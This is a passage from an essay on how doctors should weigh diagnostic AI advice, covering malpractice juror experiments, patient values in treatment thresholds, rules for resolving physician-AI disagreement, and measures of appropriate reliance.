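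The AMA represents doctors, so its proposals favour them, but part of its reasoning follows from the principle that blame requires control. In its example, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check it. A physician who couldn't have checked the recommendation shouldn't be held responsible for it.

The same reasoning creates a difficulty for the AMA, which also wants physicians to remain in the loop. Each error that a liability shield covers weakens the responsibility argument for giving physicians the final say, because they no longer have to answer for that error in court. A doctor with a shield might still have to answer to her medical board and her patient. But a shield that protected doctors who approved AI diagnoses without checking them would remove much of the stake that Parsons and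 Rodman consider essential.

### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Parsons and Rodman are probably right that doctors weigh their options differently when they must answer for a decision, but whether this improves their judgment depends on what they expect to be blamed for. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting an AI's advice can be riskier for the doctor than following it.

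For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of a case in which an AI advises a doctor on the chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

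In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts have no lay juries in such cases and rely heavily on independent medical experts. The average ratings are below, and higher numbers mean a more reasonable decision.

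| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German physicians, 2023–24 (Tacconelli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepts advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
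| Rejects advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In every group, participants gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose, which went against both the AI and normal practice. More surprisingly, a doctor who rejected advice to give an unusual dose and gave the standard one gained no clear protection. Participants in the newer study judged accepting and rejecting the unusual dose about equally reasonable, and those in the 2020 study slightly preferred accepting it.

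Tobia and colleagues point out that the patient was always harmed, so the advice the doctor accepted was wrong for her and the advice the doctor rejected was right. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants were therefore more forgiving of a doctor who followed wrong advice than of one who rejected right advice. Among US adults, the difference in their judgments narrowed from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, but the two studies also recruited and screened participants differently.

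Experiments on missed diagnoses support the same conclusion as the evidence on chemotherapy doses. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and the researchers varied what participants were told about an AI's reading of the same scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if the AI had caught the abnormality. Telling them the AI's error rates reduced this effect.

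How a radiologist works with the AI also affects whether people blame the radiologist for a mistake. A study in *Nature Health*, covered in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), described a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that the AI had correctly flagged. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, among 282 participants, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. About 53% did when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The radiologist's wrong conclusion and the harm were the same in both versions, so participants apparently gave credit for an independent judgment.

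A doctor who is unsure about an AI's advice, and who knows how jurors tend to react, therefore has a legal reason to agree with it. Tobia and colleagues note that liability also depends on how likely harm is, so a doctor who is confident that the advice is wrong should still reject it. But holding an unsure doctor responsible for the diagnosis could lead her to approve more of the AI's errors. These online experiments lacked the opposing expert witnesses of a real trial. Most malpractice claims also settle before they reach a jury, though lawyers negotiate settlements with a jury's likely verdict in mind.

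### What matters to the patient

The argument from values is that a diagnosis or prediction leaves out the patient's values. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, imagines a doctor deciding which treatment is best for a patient called Hannah. The doctor needs facts, such as how likely each treatment is to succeed. She also needs what Holm calls evaluative premises, about what is good or bad for Hannah. For example, one treatment might stop Hannah from doing something central to her quality of life, or her religion might rule it out.

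Suppose one treatment gives Hannah a 90% chance of living five years, while another gives her 85% but lets her keep playing the violin. An AI could make both figures more precise, but that wouldn't help her doctor know which treatment is better for her. Holm concludes that an AI's output, however accurate, cannot by itself determine a decision about an individual patient.

Holm also discusses an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch. An opaque AI ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor knows the system is accurate but can't tell her why it predicts better results from this operation than from the alternatives. Holm's main conclusion is that decisions shared with a patient require an explanation of the AI's output, but the example also shows that the argument from values needs correcting.

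Ranking treatments, unlike giving a bare probability, requires a system to count some results as better than others. A system that ranks the removal of both breasts first might give great weight to survival and none to keeping a breast, because its developers chose survival as the measure of success. The woman may weigh these differently, but neither she nor her doctor can see the values built into the recommendation.

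If the patient's values decide which treatment is best, though, the patient has a stronger claim to the final say than the doctor. Holm partly accepts this by endorsing shared decision making, in which doctor and patient consider the evidence together and the doctor helps the patient reach an informed preference. The doctor's role is important, but not obviously decisive. Hannah could listen to her doctor's advice and still be within her rights to choose the AI's recommendation. The argument supports the doctor's authority more directly when a patient is unconscious and nobody else can speak for her.

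Smith and colleagues take a more traditional view, in which the clinician decides how to reach a diagnosis and what to offer, and the patient chooses among the options. They say a patient's autonomy does not clearly extend to the tools her doctor uses for diagnosis, although ideally she could accept or refuse the use of AI. Because their subject is the clinician's responsibility, they state this view as an assumption, so it can't serve as an argument for the clinician's authority.

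An AI might also ask patients what matters to them. Medical Economics describes a test of Google's AMIE, a medical conversation system, in 159 simulated consultations. Physicians rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out patients' complaints and 85% of the time for taking a medical history, compared with 50% for human physicians on each. These ratings don't measure how well AMIE finds out what a patient could not bear to lose, which is a different task from asking about her symptoms. But Holm's argument doesn't rule out a system that does both and then combines Hannah's answers with the medical facts.

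Such a system would weaken the argument from values without defeating it. Hannah might have no settled view about the violin until someone asks, and the way they ask could influence her answer. She would have good reason to want a doctor or the AI's provider to be accountable for that conversation. But that reason comes from the responsibility argument, and the decision would still be Hannah's.

### Values in the diagnosis itself

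Holm says that decisions about diagnosis also involve values, but both examples are about treatment. The breathless woman's preferences don't affect whether she has pneumonia. This might suggest that an AI could settle the diagnosis and leave values to a later discussion of treatment.

But choosing which diagnosis to act on does involve values, and so does choosing the threshold at which software calls a scan abnormal. In the earlier example of 1,000 breathless patients, the software missed 30 of the 300 cases of pneumonia and raised 70 false alarms among the other 700 patients. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% but reduces specificity from 90% to 80%. The software would then find 15 more cases of pneumonia but raise 70 more false alarms. The change is worth making if a missed case is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Data can show how often each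 error happens and what its consequences are, but deciding how bad those consequences are is a value judgment.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single patient. Let $p$ be the probability that she has the disease, $M$ the harm of failing to treat it if she has it, and $F$ the harm of treating her if she doesn't. Treatment has the lower expected harm when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, that is, when

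$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed case is nine times as bad as needless treatment, the threshold falls to 10%. The calculation assumes that $p$ is well calibrated, but the software's percentage may not be.

So doctors should sometimes act on a less probable diagnosis as well as the most probable one. Suppose the software gives the woman an 80% chance of pneumonia and a 15% chance of heart failure. If missing heart failure would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary ultrasound of her heart, the threshold for ordering the ultrasound is about 9%. Her doctor should therefore order it, but couldn't tell that from a screen that showed only "pneumonia".

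The developer or the hospital usually chooses the software's threshold before the patient arrives. A doctor who sees only the word "abnormal" is therefore getting a result that depends partly on someone else's judgment of how bad each kind of error is. If she sees a calibrated probability instead, she can apply a threshold that suits her patient.

Even so, the patient's values should count, not the doctor's. One woman would accept many needless biopsies to avoid a single missed cancer, while another, who has already been through several, would not. A screening programme can't easily ask every woman in advance, but it can choose one threshold openly and apply it to everyone. If each doctor used her own threshold, two women with identical mammograms could get different results depending on who read them.

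Asking patients about their values is most useful when the probability of disease is neither very high nor very low. Suppose reasonable patients differ on how likely a disease must be before they would want treatment, with thresholds from 5% to 40%. Whether to treat a patient with a 20% chance of having it depends on how she weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed disease, so somebody needs to talk to her before the hospital acts. Her answer would not change the decision if her chance were 1% or 80%.

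## What a clinician should do when the AI disagrees

A doctor with the final say is entitled to reject the AI's diagnosis, but she still has to judge when she should. Suppose the breathless woman's doctor suspects heart failure and the software reports "pneumonia, 80%". The doctor or the software may be wrong, or the evidence may support either diagnosis.

### Mistakes, malfunctions and disagreements

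Kempt and colleagues call any mismatch between a physician's diagnosis and the software's a conflict, and sort conflicts by cause. A mistake is the physician's error, such as misreading the evidence or misusing the software, and a malfunction is the software's error. In a disagreement, sound evidence supports both of the incompatible diagnoses, or both diagnoses are wrong.

A conflict between a physician and an AI can come from a mistake, a malfunction or a disagreement. In one example, a physician uses AI as a second opinion on three patients who may have breast cancer. For the first patient, the physician copies down the wrong information about earlier cancer treatment and plans treatment as if it were her first. The AI correctly refers to the earlier treatment, so the conflict comes from the physician's mistake. For the second, the AI reports very late-stage cancer with little chance of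 recovery, although the patient has no complaints. Staff soon discover that the AI misread the images, which is a malfunction. For the third, the physician finds no cancer, but the AI finds an early stage of the disease. The physician can see how the AI reached its result and isn't certain enough to dismiss it. This is a disagreement because neither has plainly erred.

When a mistake or malfunction causes the conflict, the obvious remedy is to follow whichever side made no error. But the physician seldom knows the cause when the conflict appears. Staff caught the malfunction because the AI's result was so implausible. If the AI had misread the same images as showing early-stage cancer, the case would have looked just like the disagreement.

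The scheme is therefore more useful as a set of checks than as a way of sorting cases in advance. The breathless woman's doctor can reread the notes for a missed fever, then check that the X-ray belongs to this patient and is sharp enough to read. If the doctor finds no error, she can provisionally treat the conflict as a disagreement.

Kempt and colleagues add that a disagreement is meaningful only if the physician can understand how the AI reached its diagnosis. They compare software that responds to some arbitrary feature of an image to a parrot, since nobody can really disagree with a parrot, and they would class such a conflict as a malfunction. This condition is hard for current software to meet, because a doctor who has only a heat map may be unable to tell whether the AI's diagnosis is a reasonable alternative or a response to an arbitrary feature.

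### Three rules for settling a disagreement

One rule is to defer to the AI, which Pozzi and colleagues attribute to two pairs of authors. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who meets her obligations as a seeker of truth will align her verdict with a superior AI's. They regret this because they think it conflicts with patient-centred medicine, and they allow that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the AI. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an AI that classify a patient's skin differently, with similar confidence. They find it reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, since the AI has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Both pairs assume that a system's general record or training is a good enough reason to prefer its answer for a particular patient.

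The opposite rule is that the human overrules the AI. It draws on laws and guidelines that require human control. The 2018 Montreal Declaration, for example, calls for a human to make the final decision on matters affecting a person's life, where time and circumstances permit. The assumption is that the person responsible for a decision is also the better judge of when the AI is wrong.

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which an AI diagnosis that contradicts the physician's initial diagnosis counts as a "disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". If the AI agrees with the physician, nobody needs to do anything more.

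Kempt and Nagel assume that only people can settle a disagreement responsibly, because only people can exchange reasons. A colleague who favours pneumonia can point to the patient's fever, hear about her swollen ankles and change the diagnosis, but the software can't. They think that methods such as LIME give a doctor something to interpret but not a reason she can challenge. Language models have since complicated this argument because they do respond to objections, though a model's reply may not reflect what produced its diagnosis.

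Kempt and Nagel also offer an analogy in which a physician asks a reliable colleague for a second opinion, and the colleague disagrees but dies before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say the physician shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but the physician would still have good reason to examine the patient again. And if the colleague had agreed before dying, the two couldn't have discussed the reasons either, yet the rule treats an AI's agreement as confirmation.

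Suppose that a doctor correctly judges whether pneumonia is present in 80 of 100 patients, an AI does so in 90, and their errors are independent. They agree on 74 patients and are right in 72 of those cases. In the other 26, the AI is right in 18 and the doctor in 8. Always deferring to the AI gives 90 correct diagnoses and always overruling it gives 80, but each rule ignores one of the two opinions. If a second doctor who is also right 80% of the time decides the 26 disputed cases, she gets about 21 right, for a total of about 93. However, doctors with similar training often make similar errors. If the second doctor gets fewer than 18 of the disputed cases right, deferring to the AI would have been better.

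### A small clot and a history of bleeding

Pozzi and colleagues test all three rules on a hypothetical case drafted with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries. An untreated embolism can be fatal, so doctors usually prescribe anticoagulants, which stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. This patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. Clots this small may not always need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

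For more than five years, the hospital has used a system called PE-TER, whose recommendations are about as good as clinicians'. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would monitor the patient closely and give no drug. The patient seems stable to her and, after bad experiences, is worried about taking anticoagulants. Parker and PE-TER give the same diagnosis but recommend different treatments.

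If Parker defers, the patient gets the full dose regardless of what Parker learned at the bedside. Pozzi and colleagues say that PE-TER is good at comparing a patient with many earlier ones, while Parker can take in what this patient tells her. In their account, PE-TER draws on data from stable and generally healthy patients who did best on the full dose. Parker's patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so the match is poor and Parker has a specific reason to doubt the recommendation.

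They also object that people often exaggerate AI's accuracy. This objection weakens as more evidence, such as the o3 results described earlier, shows AI outperforming doctors. The case also can't show that doctors shouldn't defer to a superior system, because in it PE-TER only matches clinicians. If its recommendations had clearly led to better results in similar patients, Parker's impression that the patient looks stable would be a weak reason to depart from them. The patient's fear of another bleed would still matter, since a more accurate prediction doesn't determine which risks the patient is willing to take.

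If Parker overrules PE-TER outright, she may miss useful advice that could have led her to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment. Pozzi and colleagues also complain that guidelines tell people to overrule AI when necessary without saying when that is, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could reject a reliable one. They illustrate the danger with a 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, in which five people suffered serious injuries after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied comparable harm to patients.

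This is a good objection to overruling the AI by habit, but not to giving Parker the authority to overrule it. Having the final say leaves her equally free to choose the short course or monitoring. The guidelines let her decide but include little advice on how to decide well.

Calling a second physician takes time, and an embolism needs prompt treatment. The second physician might also recommend a third option to Parker, such as a drug that dissolves clots. The two physicians could discuss their reasons with each other but not with PE-TER, and they might share the same biases. The delay may be only a few minutes if a colleague is on the same ward, but a doctor working alone at night may have nobody to ask. An inconclusive second opinion could still help Parker by raising something she had overlooked.

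### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues think all three rules make the same error of looking for an authority whose judgment settles the question. They use the philosopher Keren's account of authority, in which an authority's belief gives us a reason to disregard other evidence. They think Parker should instead treat PE-TER's output as one more piece of evidence and ask why it differs from her own view.

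Parker and PE-TER may have used different evidence. PE-TER might have relied mainly on the CT scan, while Parker has also seen and spoken to the patient. They may also weigh the same evidence differently, such as how much an old bleed should count against treatment. Or the disagreement may be about values. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's is meant to reduce the risk from the clot and Parker's the risk of bleeding, so Parker should find out which the patient fears more.

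These questions give Parker more options than accepting or rejecting the advice. She could reconsider her view, order a new test or repeat an old one, adjust the dose, change the treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. Whatever she decides, she should tell the patient about the embolism, since she and PE-TER agree that it is there. Kempt and colleagues are similarly positive about conflict, quoting the philosopher John Dewey's description of it as "the gadfly of thought".

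*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* asked cardiologists what they would do if an AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease. They most often said they would order more investigations, and many said they would seek a second opinion or review the patient's records. What clinicians do may depend on whether they can investigate further. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosing ear diseases from images adopted the AI's answer in 79% of the 499 cases where it differed from their own.

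The proposal has two weaknesses. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could suit every disagreement, which is probably true but gives a junior doctor on a night shift little guidance. They also make compromise look easier than it often is. Parker can choose a treatment between monitoring and the full dose, but many diagnoses have no midpoint. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a severe heart condition or a less urgent problem in the gut. A doctor can order a test that distinguishes the two and guard against the heart condition until she has the result. Even for the embolism, a short course is right only if the evidence and the patient's wishes support it, not just because it lies between two recommendations.

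### Who has to give reasons

Kempt and colleagues hold that a physician needs reasons to reject an AI diagnosis that meets a basic standard of reasonableness, just as she would to reject a colleague's. She keeps what they call the "prerogative to be wrong", since she alone can take responsibility for the decision, but being in charge doesn't entitle her to ignore evidence. They admit that this moves the burden of justification towards the physician, which they had hoped to avoid, but they say it does so on ethical grounds, because she is responsible for the patient and not because the AI is a higher authority.

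Kempt and Nagel place no similar burden on a physician when the AI agrees with her. They argue that she has no reason to think she is mistaken when a second opinion matches her own. Under their rule, a matching diagnosis from the AI can replace a colleague's confirming opinion. In German breast cancer screening, for example, where a second expert checks the first physician's diagnosis, the hospital would need that expert only when the AI disagreed.

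If clinicians have to justify only their disagreements with an AI, agreeing is easier. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the endocrinologist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. Accepting the flag avoids that work but could lead to unnecessary and potentially harmful care.

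Such a system encourages ill-considered agreement, meaning agreement that doesn't depend on reasons bearing on whether the advice is right. Kempt and colleagues foresee physicians letting the AI go first and adjusting their diagnoses to match, so no disagreement appears. They also fear that physicians will hesitate to suggest rare diseases if an AI might contradict them. Kempt and Nagel's rule is meant to prevent the first problem by requiring the physician to make a diagnosis before consulting the AI. They accept that some physicians will ignore this requirement, and they rely on professional ethics to enforce it.

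Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justification too. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can't tell whether their agreement supports the diagnosis until they compare those reasons. For instance, one may have diagnosed pneumonia from the X-ray and the other from a blood result that belongs to another patient. A physician can't compare reasons with an opaque AI, whether it agrees with her or not. Jongsma and Sand conclude that she has to justify treating the AI's output as confirmation if she doesn't want her views "naively" confirmed. They consider the problem less serious for simple tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer by its appearance, where the link between the visible features and the disease is well understood.

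*Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* similarly advises clinicians not to treat a language model's agreement as independent confirmation, because they and the model may be reasoning from the same incomplete data. But in interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, cardiologists said they would trust or rely on an AI system if it confirmed their own view.

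How much a doctor should be reassured when the AI agrees depends on whether the two tend to make the same errors. In the earlier example, their errors were independent, and only 2 of their 74 agreements were wrong. Suppose instead that 8 of the AI's 10 errors fall on patients the doctor also gets wrong. They then agree on 86 patients and are wrong about 8 of them. Both are as accurate as before, but they disagree less often, and their agreements are more likely to be wrong.

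Jongsma and Sand object to the rule of disagreement by arguing that, if agreement and disagreement carry the same burden, a second physician must review both, and diagnosis would be slower than before the hospital had AI. Kempt and Nagel already concede some loss of efficiency, because their rule doesn't let the AI make the initial diagnosis. They would relax the rule where no doctor is available, since a patient there needs some diagnosis more than a clear line of responsibility.

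Sending every agreement to a second physician would be wasteful. If errors are independent, a second doctor who is right 80% of the time would review 74 agreements to find 2 errors, and would wrongly dispute about 14 of the 72 correct diagnoses. But a doctor can justify agreeing without calling anyone, by recording which of the patient's signs and test results support pneumonia, apart from the AI's output. This takes perhaps half a minute, which is feasible for a breathless patient in an emergency department. The doctor who has 18 seconds for each report doesn't have time for this, but she doesn't have time to justify a disagreement either. The American medical boards' federation already expects a doctor to have a rationale whether she follows the AI or rejects it.

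### A proposed standard for negligence

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, asks when English law should require a doctor to explain herself. Under that law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did and that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. Berz argues that rejecting an AI's advice isn't negligent merely because the AI has a better average record. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient, and a good average can hide poor results for people with rare conditions or from minority groups.

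Under Berz's proposal, a doctor may have to justify departing from the AI's advice if three conditions hold. The system must be lawful and suitable for the patient. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service, must have endorsed it. The doctor must also understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation. She can defend her decision by citing facts about the patient or known limitations of the system. If any condition fails, she keeps her discretion, as long as she uses it reasonably.

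Following the AI can also be negligent. Berz imagines a clinician who stops investigating after a diagnostic tool fails to flag a brain tumour. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally be reasonable. It might not be reasonable if the clinician used the tool on a kind of case it wasn't designed for, or if other evidence contradicted the result. Where the consequences are grave and the clinician can't see any rationale for the output, she may have a duty to investigate further. But if an examination or laboratory test independently supports the output, she may rely on it even if she can't explain how the AI produced it.

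Berz also wants clinicians to record the AI's output and how they accepted, modified or rejected it. English courts can already draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep records it had a duty to keep. In one case, the court viewed an employee's evidence more favourably because the employer had not carried out mandatory noise assessments. A hospital that kept no record of how its doctors used an AI could face the same treatment.

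Under this standard, Parker would need reasons for either choice in the embolism case. If PE-TER met all three conditions, she could defend monitoring by citing the small clot, the earlier bleeding and the kidney disease. If she gave the full dose instead, she would need to show that she had considered the same facts. This standard is closer to Jongsma and Sand's position than to Kempt and Nagel's.

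The condition about understanding is the weakest part of the proposal. Berz suggests that heat maps and methods such as LIME could satisfy it, but these can look convincing without showing what produced the output. A doctor could then face legal pressure to follow bad advice because it came with a plausible explanation. Berz also leaves out generative AI, so the proposal doesn't cover language models that write out their reasoning.

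For disagreements that remain, Berz suggests matching the procedure to the stakes. In emergency care or oncology, a conflict could automatically go to another physician, particularly if the AI's confidence is low. The doctor could also tell the patient about both recommendations and reach a decision with her, but shouldn't ask her to judge between doctor and AI, since she may be unable to assess either. Berz's approach would reserve Kempt and Nagel's second opinion for cases where an error could do serious harm. The breathless woman would get one, while a minor conflict over a routine X-ray might need only a note in the record.

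## Considered and ill-considered agreement

A doctor can record good reasons for agreeing with an AI even if those reasons played no part in her decision. To find out whether they did, we can ask whether she would have agreed as readily if the advice had been wrong. If so, her agreement was ill-considered, because it didn't depend on whether the advice was right. If she would have hesitated, ordered another test or refused, her agreement was considered.

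Suppose the breathless woman's doctor accepts "pneumonia, 80%", and the software then displays the same percentage and a similar red patch for a patient with heart failure, who has swollen ankles and no fever. A doctor who examines her patients and reads their blood results would probably notice that something was wrong, but one who looks only at the screen would accept the diagnosis again.

A doctor's agreement with an AI diagnosis is considered to the extent that the errors such software usually makes would have made the doctor less willing to agree. Imagining a single error isn't a sufficient test, because occasionally all the available evidence points to the wrong diagnosis and even an excellent doctor would accept it.

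Disagreement is ill-considered when the clinician would have rejected the advice just as readily if it had been right. For example, if a doctor rejects every AI diagnosis because she dislikes computers, her disagreement is ill-considered even when the AI is wrong.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar test for trust in a whole system. It calls a user's trust warranted if that trust would change when the system became more or less trustworthy. If a user trusts a system because of its polished interface, the trust is unwarranted, because it would not change if the system's predictions got worse.

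Over-reliance and under-reliance, by contrast, depend on how the case turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this kind of standard "outcome-graded" and object to it. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient was then unlucky. They also imagine an AI that recommends approving two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the recommendation counts as appropriate in the first case and over-reliance in the second. Hospitals still need to count the AI errors that clinicians accept, because those errors harm patients, but the count doesn't show whether a clinician used her judgment well.

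### Five cases

A doctor near the end of a shift accepts an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia without opening the X-ray or the notes, and the patient does have pneumonia. This isn't over-reliance, because the advice was right. But the doctor would have accepted a diagnosis of heart failure just as quickly, so her agreement was ill-considered. Jacovi and colleagues point out that people can place unwarranted trust even in a trustworthy system, and that the system will still work as they expect. A hospital is unlikely to discover this doctor's habit until the software makes a mistake.

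Another doctor examines a patient carefully. The patient has a fever, a raised white cell count and crackling sounds on one side of the chest, so the doctor agrees with the AI that it is pneumonia. The patient actually has heart failure, with fluid mostly in one lung, and a kidney infection is causing the fever and the abnormal blood result. The doctor has over-relied on the AI, but her agreement was considered, because most patients whom the AI wrongly labelled with pneumonia would lack at least one of these signs, and she would have noticed. To prevent this error, the hospital needs a better test, such as an ultrasound of the heart, rather than a more attentive doctor.

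Deliberate deference is harder to classify. Suppose a doctor knows from good trials that the software diagnoses patients like hers more accurately than she does, and she follows it without forming her own view. She would accept a wrong diagnosis as readily as a right one. But the software's record is a reason to believe the diagnosis, and she would stop deferring if that record got worse. Jacovi and colleagues consider trust based on a system's record warranted if the system was evaluated on the kinds of cases people will use it for. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which it is appropriate to follow an AI that is expected to outperform the human. Their example is a person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of the answer, advised by an AI that is right 99.999% of the time.

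The doctor's decision to defer is therefore considered, but her agreement about each patient is not a separate check on the AI's diagnosis. As Fok and Weld note, a policy based only on past performance can't make the human and the AI together more accurate than either alone. Deferring may be the best policy available to her, but the hospital shouldn't treat her signature as a second opinion.

A doctor can also accept a correct diagnosis for a false reason. Suppose a language model writes that a woman has pneumonia because she has had a fever for three days. She has pneumonia but no fever, and the model took that detail from another patient's notes. Her doctor finds the explanation convincing and accepts the diagnosis without taking her temperature. The agreement is ill-considered because the doctor would have found the same explanation just as convincing if the woman had heart failure instead.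 It would have been considered if the doctor had also found signs of pneumonia herself and relied on them.

Finally, a doctor under-relies on the AI by rejecting a correct diagnosis of pneumonia because the heat map is red over the patient's shoulder. Whether this is ill-considered depends on how often odd maps accompany correct diagnoses. Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps often miss the diseased area, so an odd map may be weak evidence of an error. Fok and Weld say that a map highlighting something outside the lung should raise concern, but they warn that an AI can be right even when its explanation is wrong. A doctor who sees such a map should diagnose the patient without the AI's help. Rejecting pneumonia because of the map alone would be a mistake, since the map is no evidence that the patient has anything else.

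### Measuring agreement across many patients

Researchers compare how often a doctor accepts correct advice with how often she accepts wrong advice, because nobody can repeat a decision with wrong advice to see what she would have done. If she accepts 75% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, the gap is 35 percentage points. A gap of zero means her agreement is unrelated to whether the advice is correct.

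A doctor's overall rate of agreement with an AI isn't enough to tell whether she accepts its advice only when it is right. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, a doctor who accepts 80% of its advice may be accepting all the right advice and none of the wrong, or she may be accepting both equally often. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which the reviewers say doesn't capture whether people relied on it appropriately.

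Even the gap partly reflects what the doctor already knew. A doctor who ignored the screen entirely would still agree with right advice more often than with wrong advice, provided that she was fairly good at diagnosis. Many experiments therefore ask people to record a first answer before they see the AI's, and count only the cases where the two differ. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two such measures:

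$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches to right advice}}{\text{switches to right advice} + \text{failures to switch to it}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{right answers kept} + \text{right answers abandoned}}$$

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets, including four on diagnosing skin lesions or finding lesions during colonoscopy. When people's first answers conflicted with the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of only 14 points. They usually kept their own answer in both cases.

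Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate these two tendencies. Let $H$ be the share of right advice a person accepts and $F$ the share of wrong advice. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(50\%)=0$ and higher shares give higher values. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The first number, $d'$, measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong, and is zero if they can't. The second, $c$, measures their general readiness to accept advice, and is negative if they tend to accept it and positive if they tend to reject it. The rates of 34% and 20% give a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about 0.6, which indicates that participants were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds.

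The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies. A doctor who can't tell right advice from wrong needs better evidence or more skill, while one who can but accepts too readily needs to demand more evidence before agreeing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a threshold for acceptance too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

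These measures are harder to use when the software is accurate, because clinicians see few errors. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor who sees 200 cases receives about ten wrong recommendations. If she accepts four of them, her true rate of accepting errors could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Researchers can pool many doctors' results, but a hospital that wants to assess one doctor may have to wait years or test her on selected cases.

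Asking clinicians whether they trust the software is easier than testing whether their agreement with it is well considered, but it doesn't answer that question. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Most of these relied on self-reports, and only six measured whether trust matched the AI's performance.

### What the rates can't show about one decision

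A doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it and a doctor who deliberately defers to a proven system have the same acceptance rates. Both accept all of the right advice and all of the wrong advice, so the gap between the two rates is zero for each doctor. The rates don't show that their reasons differ. Similarly, if a doctor checks every case carefully in the morning and none at night, her average describes neither kind of decision and doesn't show which kind a particular patient received.

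The problem is worst when the doctor's first diagnosis matches the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers can't infer reliance then, because the person would have given the same answer anyway. But the doctor may have planned to order another test and cancelled it when the AI agreed with her. Her diagnosis didn't change, so neither measure based on changed answers would detect the AI's influence.

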